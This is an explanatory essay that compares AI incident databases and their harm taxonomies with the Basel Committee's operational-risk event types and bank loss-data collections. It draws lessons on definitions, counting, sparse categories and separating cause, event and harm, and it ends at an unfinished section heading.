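# AI Incident and Harm Taxonomies and the Lessons of Banking Loss Data

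## Operational losses in banks and incidents in AI

An AI incident taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting events in which AI systems have harmed people or come close to it. Several organisations now record such events in public databases. Each has had to decide which events to include, how to categorise them, and where one event ends and the next begins. Bank supervisors faced much the same problems around 2001, when they drew up a common scheme of seven event types for losses from fraud, error, system failure and misconduct. Banks have classified their losses under that scheme ever since, so anyone who classifies AI incidents can learn from more than two decades of their experience.

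### What banks count

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people and systems, or from external events. The regulation expert Gulija gives an example of each in *PRIMER*: poor management of collateral, an incompetent employee, an error in an accounting system, and an earthquake. The term includes legal risk, such as the cost of losing a lawsuit, but excludes strategic risk (losses from poor business decisions) and reputational risk.

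A loss event is an operational failure that costs a bank a measurable amount of money. Suppose a clerk who should send a customer €5,000 types an extra zero and sends €50,000, and the customer spends the extra €45,000 before anyone notices. The clerk's error is a loss event that costs the bank €45,000. If a borrower fails to repay a loan, the bank has a credit loss instead, and if its bonds fall in price, it has a market loss.

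Most loss events are about as mundane as this one. Gulija notes that banks typically have a great many small losses and a few enormous ones. One of the enormous losses, which a trader in Singapore had hidden, led to the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995 and helped make operational risk a respectable subject. Three years later the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards for banks, published its first guidance on managing operational risk.

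The Committee became interested in loss data because of a rule about capital, the money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. In 2004 it published Basel II, a framework that for the first time required banks to hold a minimum amount of capital against operational losses as well as against bad loans and market falls. The simplest of the three permitted ways to calculate the capital needed for operational losses was to take 15% of a bank's gross income, which is easy to compute but only loosely connected with the risk. If a bank earned less from interest and fees, its capital requirement fell, and Gulija mentions banks whose operational losses rose while the requirement did not change. The most advanced method let a bank use its own model, provided that the model drew on four kinds of input, two of which were the bank's own loss data and loss data from other banks.

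The second kind mattered because of those few enormous losses. A bank that has never had a loss on the scale of Barings' cannot learn from its own records how likely one is. A group of banks founded the consortium ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, in 2002 to pool loss data. Members submit their own loss events under common rules and get anonymised data from the whole pool in return.

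Basel III, which the Committee finalised in December 2017, replaces all three methods with one formula, so banks can no longer use their own models for this purpose. The formula still includes loss history, now as a multiplier, but national authorities may decide how to apply it, and for smaller banks the multiplier is always one.

### What counts as an AI incident

AI has no equivalent of the Committee's definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the meaning of "incident" as of July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that definitions still differed on whether to include harm that never occurred. Most incident collections use one of two wordings.

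The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive edited by Atherton and McGregor. Their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) defines an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people ..." in which an AI system "is implicated". The definition includes "alleged" because the editors do not rule on whether a claim is true, which is also why so many of their titles contain the word "reportedly". To decide whether an AI system is "implicated", they apply a but-for test and exclude the event if that particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

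The other wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, which published it in May 2024. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* repeats it: an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

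- injury or damage to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms but has not yet done so.

The two definitions differ on near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. AIID counts them as incidents (its phrase is "near harm"), while the OECD counts them as hazards. For a near miss to count, AIID requires that something outside the AI system prevented the harm, so a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. AIID puts risks that have not yet produced any event in a separate category, "issue". The OECD's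 hazard category covers all of these cases without subdividing them.

| What happened | AIID | OECD wording |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car injures a cyclist | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops a payment to a scammer who used a cloned voice | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| Researchers show that a kind of model is open to an attack nobody has yet carried out | Issue | Hazard |

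In practice, cases do not always fit the table neatly. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a case from Miaoli in Taiwan, where a scammer had used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man for money towards a funeral. Bank staff and police recognised the pictures as fakes and stopped him from paying. Nobody lost anything, so on a strict reading of the OECD's wording this was a hazard. The OECD nevertheless classified it as an incident because the use of AI "directly led to an attempted harm". The episode would not appear in the bank's own loss data, because no money left the account and the money was not the bank's.

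### Four collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation that exists to run AIID, does so with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news story and sometimes a court filing or a regulator's notice, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. In TIME, Booth (2026) called the result "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports", but a few people contribute much of the material. The AI Incident Database's contributors' leaderboard lists 902 new incidents for Daniel Atherton, its lead editor, and 93 for the next named person. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. By late November the numbering had reached 1836, according to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page. The actual count is lower because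 editors retire a number when they merge one record into another.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is about ten times as large, with roughly 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026, and is almost entirely automated. An OECD expert group develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. Language models then sort the clusters that touch on AI, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also label the individual articles, and if these labels disagree with the cluster's label, AIM uses the most common article label. The OECD gives two figures for the daily yield, around 10 and 30.

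AIM is larger than AIID partly because it counts hazards as well as incidents, and a hazard can have very little substance. In early December, the hazards included a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and a warning about human extinction from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic. AIID's editors would normally reject both, since neither describes an event in which an AI system did harm or nearly did.

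Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository in 2019. It too accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm". A failure that a company keeps quiet therefore does not meet the definition, however severe it is.

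The fourth collection is the AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and all its incidents come from AIID's reports. MIT researchers have a language model classify the reports, through software that the company Arcola AI built and runs. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists five sets of categories, including the cause of an incident and the type of risk. For severity, MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists thirteen kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Because the tracker and AIID use the same reports, a trend that appears in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

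### Whose loss, and who finds out

Banking and AI differ most in whose losses are recorded and how the recorders learn of them. A bank records its own losses, in money, from its own books. The clerk's €45,000 is missing from an account, and somebody eventually has to explain the gap. AI incident databases mostly record harm to others, which their maintainers learn about from the news. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database carried the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient. An AI tool that transcribes medical appointments had reportedly added to her record the false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The database has the case because she told a broadcaster. No ledger records this kind of harm, and nobody has put a dollar figure on it.

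The two kinds of record can overlap. In one AIID incident from 2026, scammers extorted $13,000 using a purportedly AI-generated copy of the voice of a Washington man's daughter. A bank would have a fraud loss to record only if it refunded the money; otherwise, the family bore the loss.

Banks also had a supervisor who wanted the data, but most companies that use AI have none. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) surveyed the reporting duties in force or planned as of May 2026 and found only narrow ones. The European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk systems and with the most powerful general-purpose models. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply to only a handful of leading developers. The great majority of the world's AI systems fall under no such rule.

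Even so, an editor at AIID faces some of the same questions as a clerk recording a bank's losses. One is whether to classify a case by its cause, the event or the harm. Green's case could be classified as a transcription error (the cause), a false medical record (the event) or a patient's distress (the harm). Another question is how to count events. On 4 December 2026 AIM listed a fall in the price of bitcoin to below $50,000 as two hazards, under different titles. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a single faulty model that harms many people in many places counts as one incident or thousands.

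It can also be hard to decide which events to include. An operational failure in a bank's lending can look like a bad loan. Similarly, a company's AI project can leak employees' data through weak access controls, a case that Atherton and McGregor exclude because no AI component caused the leak. Even when the scope is clear, two people or two language models may label the same event differently, as the Miaoli scam suggests. Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme built around the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other", yet every revision makes old and new records harder to compare.

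Mengesha and colleagues find that AI incident collections built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or widely spread harm. The number of recorded incidents may rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested in them. Telling these explanations apart requires an exposure measure, the quantity by which a count of events is divided to give a rate. A bank can at least use its income or its number of transactions, but for most AI systems nobody outside the company knows how many people use them or how many decisions they make.

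## The seven Basel event types and the first attempts to fill them

The seven event types began as columns in a questionnaire that the Basel Committee sent to banks in May 2001. It asked them to list their operational losses of the previous three years, event by event, and supplied a common set of categories to make the answers comparable. The survey instructions, *QIS 2* (2001), already contain these categories in almost the form that Basel II adopted three years later.

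### The categories and how to choose between them

| Event type (Level 1) | What it covers | A Level 3 example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts meant to defraud, to misappropriate property or to get round the law, regulations or company policy, with at least one insider involved (but not discrimination) | A trader deliberately leaves a transaction unreported |
| External fraud | Acts by a third party meant to defraud, to misappropriate property or to get round the law | Robbery |
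| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety laws or agreements, personal injury claims, and discrimination | Someone slips and falls on the premises |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failure to meet a professional obligation to specific clients, or a fault in the nature or design of a product | Account churning (needless trades that earn the broker commission) |
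| Damage to physical assets | Loss of or damage to physical assets from natural disasters or other events | Vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Disruption of business, or failure of systems | A power cut |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transaction processing or process management, and trouble with trading counterparties and suppliers | A data entry error |

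The clerk who typed an extra zero made a data entry error, which belongs in the last row (execution, delivery and process management), while the losses that the Barings trader hid belong in the first row (internal fraud).

The Committee divided the seven Level 1 categories into 20 subdivisions at Level 2 and about 70 examples at Level 3, spread very unevenly. Execution has six subdivisions and 20 examples. System failures have a single subdivision, "Systems", with four examples: hardware, software, telecommunications and utility outages. Other technology problems fall under different event types. Hacking damage is external fraud, a model error is a product flaw under clients and products, and the "misoperation" of a model or system is an execution failure. A bank that wanted to know what its technology had cost it would have to search at least four event types. Some headings describe causes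 (fraud) and others describe effects (damage to assets), so overlaps are hard to avoid.

The Basel Committee drew a decision tree to help banks choose an event type. A bank first checks that the event affected its financial results, that the loss was above the reporting threshold and that it did not stem from a business decision, since strategic losses lie outside operational risk. The bank then asks whether anyone intended to defraud, or to break the law or company policy. If someone did, the event is internal fraud when a member of staff took part and external fraud otherwise. If no one did, the bank checks for a breach of employment or safety law, then for physical damage, then for a breakdown of technology or utilities. If none of these fits, the event goes under clients and products when the bank failed in a professional duty to a client, and under execution in all other cases, including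 routine processing errors that affected a client.

The order of the questions affects the counts. If a hacker shuts down a payment system, the bank answers yes to the question about intent and never reaches the one about technology. If a flood ruins the server room, the question about physical damage also comes before the one about technology. The system failures column therefore includes only unintended breakdowns that did not begin with damage to a building or machine, and the execution column includes whatever is left.

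### A grid of 56 cells

The Committee also divided banking into eight business lines: corporate finance (such as mergers and share issues), trading and sales, retail banking, commercial banking, payment and settlement, agency services (such as holding securities for clients), asset management, and retail brokerage. A grid with business lines as rows and event types as columns has 56 cells. The clerk's error goes in the retail banking row, under execution.

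The Committee wanted this much detail because it planned to calculate capital cell by cell. Under its proposed Internal Measurement Approach, a bank would estimate the expected loss in each cell from its own history and an exposure measure such as gross income. For five of the seven event types, the formula in the survey instructions simplifies to this:

expected loss = current exposure × (number of past events × average loss) ÷ past exposure

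Suppose a bank's retail business had an income of €1 billion and suffered 200 external frauds averaging €10,000, a total of €2 million. If its income has since grown to €1.2 billion, the formula gives an expected loss of €2.4 million. If the bank recorded no events in a cell, the formula gives zero, whether the bank was safe, was lucky or kept poor records. The Committee also intended to use the survey to check the categories, and said it would consider merging or splitting them once it had seen the data.

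### From questionnaire to Basel II

Basel II's definition of operational risk came from the industry. In 1999 PricewaterhouseCoopers conducted a survey for three trade associations and arrived at nearly the same wording, except that its version covered "direct or indirect loss". A 2000 article on the legal information service i-law described this as apparently the first "consensus" definition, but doubted that it set a boundary accountants could use. Finextra's *BBA launches operational risk database* reports that one of the three associations, the British Bankers' Association, adopted nearly the same words for its pooled loss database.

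The Committee adopted the definition in January 2001. In *Operational Risk* (2001), the economist Charles Goodhart began by calling the risk "extremely hard to define" and then quoted the Committee's definition. Later that year the Committee dropped "direct or indirect" from the wording. The shorter version appears in Cole's slides on the September 2001 working paper, *Basel Committee Proposals for Operational Risk*. The change made little difference to the survey, because the May instructions already excluded indirect costs such as lost revenue.

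It is less clear who first thought of the seven event types. Moosa (2007), in *The Taxonomy of Operational Risk*, credits the Basel Committee "with the help of the industry". The industry's recorded complaints were about other matters. The Committee published its working paper, *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk*, on 28 September 2001 and gave banks about a month to comment. Several wrote that they might have to count the same loss twice, once as operational risk and once as credit or market risk. Banks also struggled with the business lines, since a central department such as payroll serves all of them. Moosa similarly objects that the regulatory business lines do not match how banks organise themselves.

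The event types changed little in these years. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification*, from the April 2003 draft, differs from the 2001 list in little more than one word ("consumer" became "customer"). The *Detailed loss event type classification* in the rulebook of SAMA, Saudi Arabia's central bank, lists the same seven types and 20 subdivisions. The Committee had raised the possibility of merging or splitting the Level 1 categories, but Basel II kept all seven in 2004. European regulators revised the subdivisions in 2025.

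The Committee did change how the grid was used. In the September 2001 paper it replaced the Internal Measurement Approach with the Advanced Measurement Approaches, the own-model method that went into Basel II, so banks no longer had to apply a set formula to each cell. It kept the categories, though it had designed them for the earlier calculation. According to Cole, the whole accord was meant to be finished in the second half of 2002, so it was nearly two years late.

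### Thirty banks and 27,371 events

Thirty banks from 11 countries in Europe, North America, Asia and Africa answered the survey, formally the second Quantitative Impact Study, Tranche 2. The Basel Committee published the results in *The Quantitative Impact Study for Operational Risk* (2002). The banks reported 27,371 loss events for 1998 to 2000, with gross losses totalling €2.6 billion.

| Event type | Events | Share of events | Gross loss (€ million) | Share of gross loss |
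|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 745 | 3% | 279 | 11% |
| External fraud | 9,961 | 36% | 531 | 20% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 741 | 3% | 76 | 3% |
| Clients, products and business practices | 1,749 | 6% | 719 | 28% |
| Damage to physical assets | 1,225 | 4% | 79 | 3% |
| Business disruption and system failures | 1,456 | 5% | 21 | 0.8% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 11,494 | 42% | 908 | 35% |

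Retail banking accounted for two-thirds of the events. Two of its cells, external fraud and execution, held 53% of all events in the grid. Of the 56 cells, 22 had fewer than 20 events each. These 22 cells held 176 events, less than 1% of the total, and one of them (physical damage in asset management) had none.

A cell with few events could still have large losses. Corporate finance had only three cases of external fraud in three years, but they cost €25.2 million, more than all 1,456 system failures combined. Across the whole collection, about 59% of events cost less than €10,000 each and made up 1% of the total loss value, while the 39 events above €10 million made up 45%. The value shares in the table therefore depend heavily on which cells a few dozen events fell into.

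The Basel Committee warned readers not to treat either set of shares as a ranking of risk. A bank can plan for card fraud losses that stay about the same every year. Judging the risk requires knowing how much the number and size of losses vary around their average, and three years of data from 30 banks were too little to show much about rare, severe losses.

The shares also depended on the Committee's decision to leave out roughly 35,000 additional external frauds in retail banking, all reported by a single bank and worth a little over €80 million in total, or about €2,300 each. The Committee excluded them because there were so many and because it had doubts about how to interpret them. Including them would have raised external fraud from 36% to 72% of the events and lowered execution errors from 42% to 18%, while adding only about 3% to the total value. The decision was defensible, but the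 survey's best-known result, the large share of execution errors, depends heavily on this exclusion, which is reported in a footnote.

Only six of the 30 banks called their data fully comprehensive. Another five said theirs were comprehensive for some business lines or event types, and the remaining 19 either said that their data were not comprehensive or gave no information. The number of events per bank ranged from zero to more than 3,500. Three banks that each reported between 2,000 and 3,000 events said that their lists were incomplete, while one with fewer than 200 considered its list complete.

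### Blanks, zeros and minus signs

The Committee's working group spent much of its time finding out what the banks' figures meant. It had given banks a database file to fill in, but many found it hard to use and sent altered versions or their own spreadsheets instead. Some figures were in thousands, others in millions or billions, and banks did not always say which. Some banks put minus signs in front of losses, and others put them in front of recoveries. Banks wrote percentages both as 10% and as 0.10. Each ambiguity took time to resolve and could cause errors, so the Basel Committee concluded that it should specify the units in advance and forbid changes to the form.

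Missing values did more lasting damage. For each event, the Committee had asked how much the bank had recovered from insurers or others, but it had not said what to enter if the bank did not know. Banks reported a recovery for 12% of the events and left the field blank for more than a quarter. A blank could mean that the bank had recovered nothing or that it had no information, so the true share of events with a recovery could be anywhere from 12% to close to 40%. Even this range is uncertain, because some of the zeros may also have stood for missing data. The Committee considered telling banks to enter a zero only if they knew the amount was zero, and otherwise to leave the field blank.

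To identify double counting, the Committee asked banks to mark any event they also recorded as a credit or market loss, and to say how much of the loss the two records shared. Hardly any did, but double counting was one of the industry's main worries, so the empty fields clearly did not mean that the problem was rare. The Committee thought it might have asked the question badly and suggested consulting the industry on how to word it.

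The working group had also written a "fact sheet" on each bank's submission, which recorded the currency and units, whether the data were comprehensive, and whether the bank had used the standard definitions of business lines and event types. For some banks, that last point remained unclear. The sheets were very useful but laborious to compile afterwards, so the Committee proposed that banks fill them in themselves next time.

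### The collections of 2002 and 2008

The Committee applied several of these lessons when it repeated the survey in June 2002. According to the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Data Collection Exercise* (2002), banks had to report a single year, 2001, on a structured spreadsheet with built-in consistency checks. They no longer had to break losses down by their effect on the accounts, supply quarterly totals, or report the number and value of transactions. The Committee added questions about each bank's internal reporting threshold and the recoveries it still expected. It also added a "corporate centre" category for losses in central departments, outside the eight business lines, but kept the event types as they were.

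This time 89 banks from 19 countries took part, and the Basel Committee summarised their data in *The 2002 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2003). According to Moosa, the banks reported 47,269 events worth €7.8 billion, three times the value of the first collection, over a period one third as long. External fraud made up 43% of the events and execution errors 35%, while system failures fell to 1%. In a French banking magazine, Roy-Larentry and Rivière (2003) reported that the average number of losses per bank had risen from 195 in 2000 to 531. The two sets of banks were different, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain a near tripling in one year.

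The biggest change by value was in damage to physical assets, which accounted for 3% of gross losses in the first collection. Moosa gives its share in 2001 as 24%, and the Committee later put it at 29%. Roy-Larentry and Rivière attribute the rise to the attacks of 11 September and natural disasters such as floods.

The 2008 collection was far larger. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 121 banks from 17 countries, 119 of which submitted a total of 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. Only 1.6% of these losses reached €20,000, but they made up 90% of the value, and the Committee restricted most of its comparisons to them. Banks had to supply at least three years of data. The number of recorded losses tends to fluctuate while a bank is setting up its reporting, so the Committee also identified a period for each bank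 in which the number had stabilized.

The Committee also collected scenarios for the first time. These were the banks' own informed guesses about how often losses of various sizes might occur, and banks used them because they had few large losses on record. Sixty-five banks submitted 9,687 scenarios. At many banks, scenarios of more than €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about twenty to one.

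Among losses of at least €20,000, execution errors now made up 31% of events and external fraud 26%. Failures involving clients or products made up only 18% of events but 52% of the value. Corporate finance's share of the value rose from 2% in the 2002 collection to 28%, largely because of a few very large losses, while the share from physical damage fell back from 29% to 1%. System failures again made up at most 2% of events and less than 2% of the value.

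### How to read an almost empty cell

In the first collection, physical damage in commercial banking looked unimportant. Banks reported 285 events over three years, costing a total of €14 million. Moosa reproduces a 2002 Committee table that rates physical damage low for both frequency and severity. In the next collection, this cell had the largest losses of all 56. A cell can thus hold little because the events that belong in it are rare, and a few ordinary years do not show how large the losses will be in an exceptional one.

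Other cells held few losses because banks had not yet started looking for them. In the United States, 23 large banks reported 2,079 losses of more than $10,000 for 1999, 7,709 for 2001 and 16,080 for 2003, according to American Banker's *Risk Study*. The actual number of losses is unlikely to have risen almost eightfold in four years, so a good part of the increase probably came from better records. Record-keeping also improved unevenly across event types. The Basel Committee suggested that external fraud had a smaller share of events in 2008 than in 2002 because many banks had tracked fraud long before they tracked anything else, and their records of other event types were only then catching up.

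The system failures column has stayed nearly empty through all three collections, which makes late record-keeping a less convincing explanation. The rules account for at least some of the gap, through both the order of questions in the decision tree and the limits on which costs count. The Basel Committee gave the example of a computer fault that interrupts trading while prices move against the bank. The bank should include the cost of closing its position, payments to clients, a consultant's fee and overtime pay, but not the revenue it failed to earn or any new hardware it buys as a result. Lost business may well be the main cost of many breakdowns, in which case the database captures only a small part of the damage. The first collection is consistent with this. Banks reported 570 system failures in retail banking, but only 19 of them cost more than €10,000, so a threshold at that level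 excludes almost all of them.

Banks can also record events in cells where few people would look for them. When North American banks lost large sums in 2002 through accounting fraud at some of their corporate clients, they recorded the losses under "clients, products and business practices", so anyone who searched the fraud columns would have missed them. Many banks assign employment disputes to head office, so the employment cells of the business lines contain fewer events than the number of disputes would suggest. The law also affects how many events a cell contains. Employment was the most frequent event type in the Brazilian and Indian data because Brazilian banks face a great deal of labour litigation.

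AI incident databases are likely to have more nearly empty cells than the banks' data did, because they contain far fewer events. The 2001 collection averaged 489 events per cell, yet 22 cells had fewer than 20. MIT's tracker combines thirteen kinds of harm with five levels of severity, so its 1,600 incidents are spread over 65 cells, or about 25 per cell if each is counted once. Many of these cells would be sparse even if the editors missed nothing. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the harm is rare, and a poor reason to drop the category. If the Committee had dropped physical damage after the first collection, it would have had no column for the most expensive cell of 2001.

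Unseen events are probably a bigger problem for AI than they were for banks, because most AI collections rely on the news. Moosa selected 62 operational losses at random from media reports and sorted them by Basel event type. Only three, or 5%, were execution errors, the most common type in the banks' own data at 42%. Internal fraud and failures towards clients made up 60% of the media sample but 9% of what the banks reported. The comparison is rough, since the sample included manufacturers, cities and universities, and newspapers tend to report large losses. But if an AI database contains very few routine errors, such as wrong amounts on invoices or misread forms, news coverage may well have left them out.

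Banks could fill such gaps by going back to their accounts. The editors of an AI database cannot, but they can adopt the Committee's distinction between a zero and a blank. Suppose a database has no incidents in which AI disrupted a power grid. If its editors have searched the grid operators' outage reports and found no such incidents, they should enter a zero. If they have only read newspapers, and operators do not tell newspapers which software failed, they should leave the category blank. They could also search neighbouring categories and rejected records, in case an editor filed a grid failure as a cyberattack or excluded it because nobody mentioned AI at the time.

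## Separating cause, event and harm

Patient Rebecca Green's medical record wrongly mentioned psychedelic mushrooms. An editor filing her case can label it by its cause (why it happened), the event (what happened) or the harm (the damage that followed). If a database offers these labels in a single list and the editor can choose only one, the totals will depend on who files each case.

The line between cause and event is partly a convention, because each step in a chain causes the next. The transcription error in Green's case had its own causes, perhaps including a noisy recording. A database therefore needs a rule about which step to treat as the event, as banks did.

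### One trading loss, three labels

*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) sets out the rules that ORX's members follow when they pool their losses. It gives the example of a trader who loses €10 million and is dismissed for alleged rogue trading. Suppose the bank had also let the trader confirm the trades, so nobody else looked at them.

| Dimension | Question | Label for this loss |
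|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why did it happen? | Nobody else checked the trades |
| Event | What happened? | Unauthorised trading (internal fraud) |
| Harm | What damage followed? | A €10 million write-down |

A manager who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause because, as Moosa points out, only a breakdown by cause shows where to act. In this case, the bank would have someone else confirm trades. The accountants need to know the harm, which banks call the effect. Moosa lists six effects that the Basel Committee recognises: write-downs, regulatory penalties, legal payments, compensation to customers, lost physical assets and "loss of recourse", which occurs when an operational failure causes a third party not to pay the bank what it owes.

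The event label can change while the cause and harm stay the same. Laycock notes that if the trader wins in court, the loss is not internal fraud, but it might be some other operational loss or just a market loss. Either way, the bank lost €10 million and had nobody checking the trades.

The cause is usually the hardest to determine. An investigator could blame the trader's greed, the missing check or the software that let one person do both jobs, and all three could be correct. Moosa calls the relations between causes, events and effects "complex and indeterminate".

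### The case against the Basel categories

Moosa begins with Basel's definition of operational risk, which lists four causes of loss: processes, people, systems and external events. Basel's seven event types should instead describe what happened. Moosa complains that the four causes do not map onto the types of loss in a straightforward way.

A data entry error may come from a tired clerk (people), the lack of a second check (processes), a screen that accepts an extra zero (systems) or wrong figures from a supplier (external events). A fault in a bank's technology can also be recorded under any of several event types. A bank therefore cannot work out from its event types how much it lost through bad systems or careless staff.

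The definition determines which losses a bank records, and the categories determine how it sorts them. The two can use different criteria, just as a library can accept only books in French and shelve them by subject. This part of the criticism therefore matters only to someone who expects to learn the causes of losses from the seven category totals.

A more serious problem is that some of the Basel Committee's categories name causes or effects instead of events, so one event can fit two categories. A vandal who smashes a cash machine breaks the law on purpose, so the question about intent in the Committee's decision tree seems to point to external fraud. Yet the Committee lists vandalism as an example of damage to physical assets.

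Sorting by cause would not obviously have worked better. Moosa's table of operational risks by cause puts employee error under process risk rather than people risk, and it puts hacking under technology risk but burglary under external risk. In Moosa's table of famous losses, the cause column lists management incompetence for the American firm Kidder Peabody but internal fraud, which is an event type, for the oil company Yukos. Moosa also reports that Peccia, another writer on operational risk, thought classifying by cause leads to errors and double counting. Peccia preferred to sort losses by their impact on a bank's results, which would help explain swings in earnings but do little to prevent future losses.

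### How ORX repaired the event type

ORX stayed close to the Basel categories but used them to classify only what happened. Laycock defines the event type as the answer to "What happened to give rise to this Operational Risk loss?" and leaves the reasons to a separate causal analysis. Members may sometimes split a loss between business lines, but they must assign it to a single event type. Banks still record causes, because the regulatory guidance that Laycock quotes calls for "some descriptive information" about them. A bank can therefore write down what it knows about a cause without having to categorize it.

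ORX also changed some of the labels. Laycock illustrates one of its event types, "Disasters & Public Safety", with a disease outbreak in Hong Kong that causes a bank to settle trades late, hire consultants to fill gaps and pay to disinfect its offices. The outbreak damages no building or machine, so it fits the ORX label better than Basel's "damage to physical assets".

The rule is most useful for lawsuits. Laycock treats a lawsuit as the result of something earlier, although it looks like an event because it has a date, a file number and large bills. ORX's members file it under the conduct alleged. If clients sue because a bank sold them unsuitable investments, the bank records the case under "Suitability, Disclosure & Fiduciary". A fine from the tax authorities likewise goes under the conduct that led to it. A separate category for lawsuits would have grouped bad advice, discrimination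 and forged cheques together, though they have little else in common.

An allegation may be false. When it is unclear whether an operational failure took place, as with the rogue trader, the bank reports nothing until the case is settled. Laycock also mentions a bank that sues a fund manager for fraud. If the court finds that the manager was merely bad at the job, the bank has no operational event to report.

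AIID records alleged harm, so it cannot reasonably wait for verdicts, but it could still follow the part of the rule that classifies a lawsuit by the conduct behind it. If parents sue a company over what its chatbot told their child, the editors could file the case under the chatbot's alleged conduct and flag whether a court has confirmed the allegation. If they filed it under "litigation", a search for similar conversations would miss it.

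### What the AI taxonomies classify

AIID hosts several taxonomies, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main taxonomies into those that sort incidents by cause and those that sort them by harm.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy belongs to the first group. An editor records the system's goal (such as face recognition), the method it uses (such as a transformer, the kind of neural network in most chatbots) and the technical failure (such as distributional bias, a skew in the data). The editor also marks each label as "known" or "potential". Only the failure is a cause, since the goal and method describe the system. If a self-driving car hit a cyclist, an editor could fill in all three fields without mentioning the cyclist.

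MIT's causal taxonomy is much coarser. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the outcome, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after deployment. These three fields are easier to fill in than GMF's technical failures, but they explain less. "AI, unintentional, after deployment" describes both a car that fails to see a cyclist and a chatbot that invents a court case, though the two need quite different remedies.

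The harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, starts with the harm. An AI harm exists only if an identifiable person, organisation or other entity has suffered harm or faced the possibility of it, and the harm is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the framework separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Its categories include physical health and safety, financial loss and violations of human rights.

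CSET's framework mostly keeps to one dimension, with two exceptions. First, it requires a link between the harm and an AI system, so an editor must judge what caused the harm before recording it. Second, it includes violations of human rights, but a violation is a breach of a rule, which is closer to an event than to damage. If police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty face match, the violation is the wrongful arrest, and the damage might be a night in a cell and a lost job.

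MIT's domain taxonomy mixes the dimensions most. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Only some of the domains in this taxonomy are harms, although Sidhu and colleagues call it "harm-oriented". Discrimination is a harm, but "malicious actors" describes who was behind the incident, and "failures and limitations" describes what went wrong with the system. The case of the Washington man extorted with a copy of his daughter's voice would belong under malicious actors, and the domain would not show that anyone lost money. MIT's tracker records this separately, under its thirteen kinds of harm. The domains were designed for risks that might arise, where it is natural to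 group a threat with its consequences. Sidhu and colleagues ask how well such categories suit incidents that have already happened.

AIAAIC's categories concern harm, including physical, psychological, financial and environmental harm. But its definition of an incident mixes events, such as a disruption, with harms, such as a loss. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an incident "takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis".

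| Taxonomy | Cause | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical failure | No field | No field |
| MIT causal | Who, intent and timing | No field | No field |
| MIT domain | In some domains | In some domains | In some domains |
| CSET | As a condition | No separate field | Main subject |
| AIAAIC harm categories | No field | No field | Main subject |

None of the five taxonomies has a field for the event, the one dimension that ORX's members must classify. Databases generally describe the event in the title and description, so people can read what happened but cannot easily count events of each type. Sidhu and colleagues see no problem in using several taxonomies at once, because people use them to answer different questions. That seems right, but even all five together would have no field for the event.

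### Twenty visa applications

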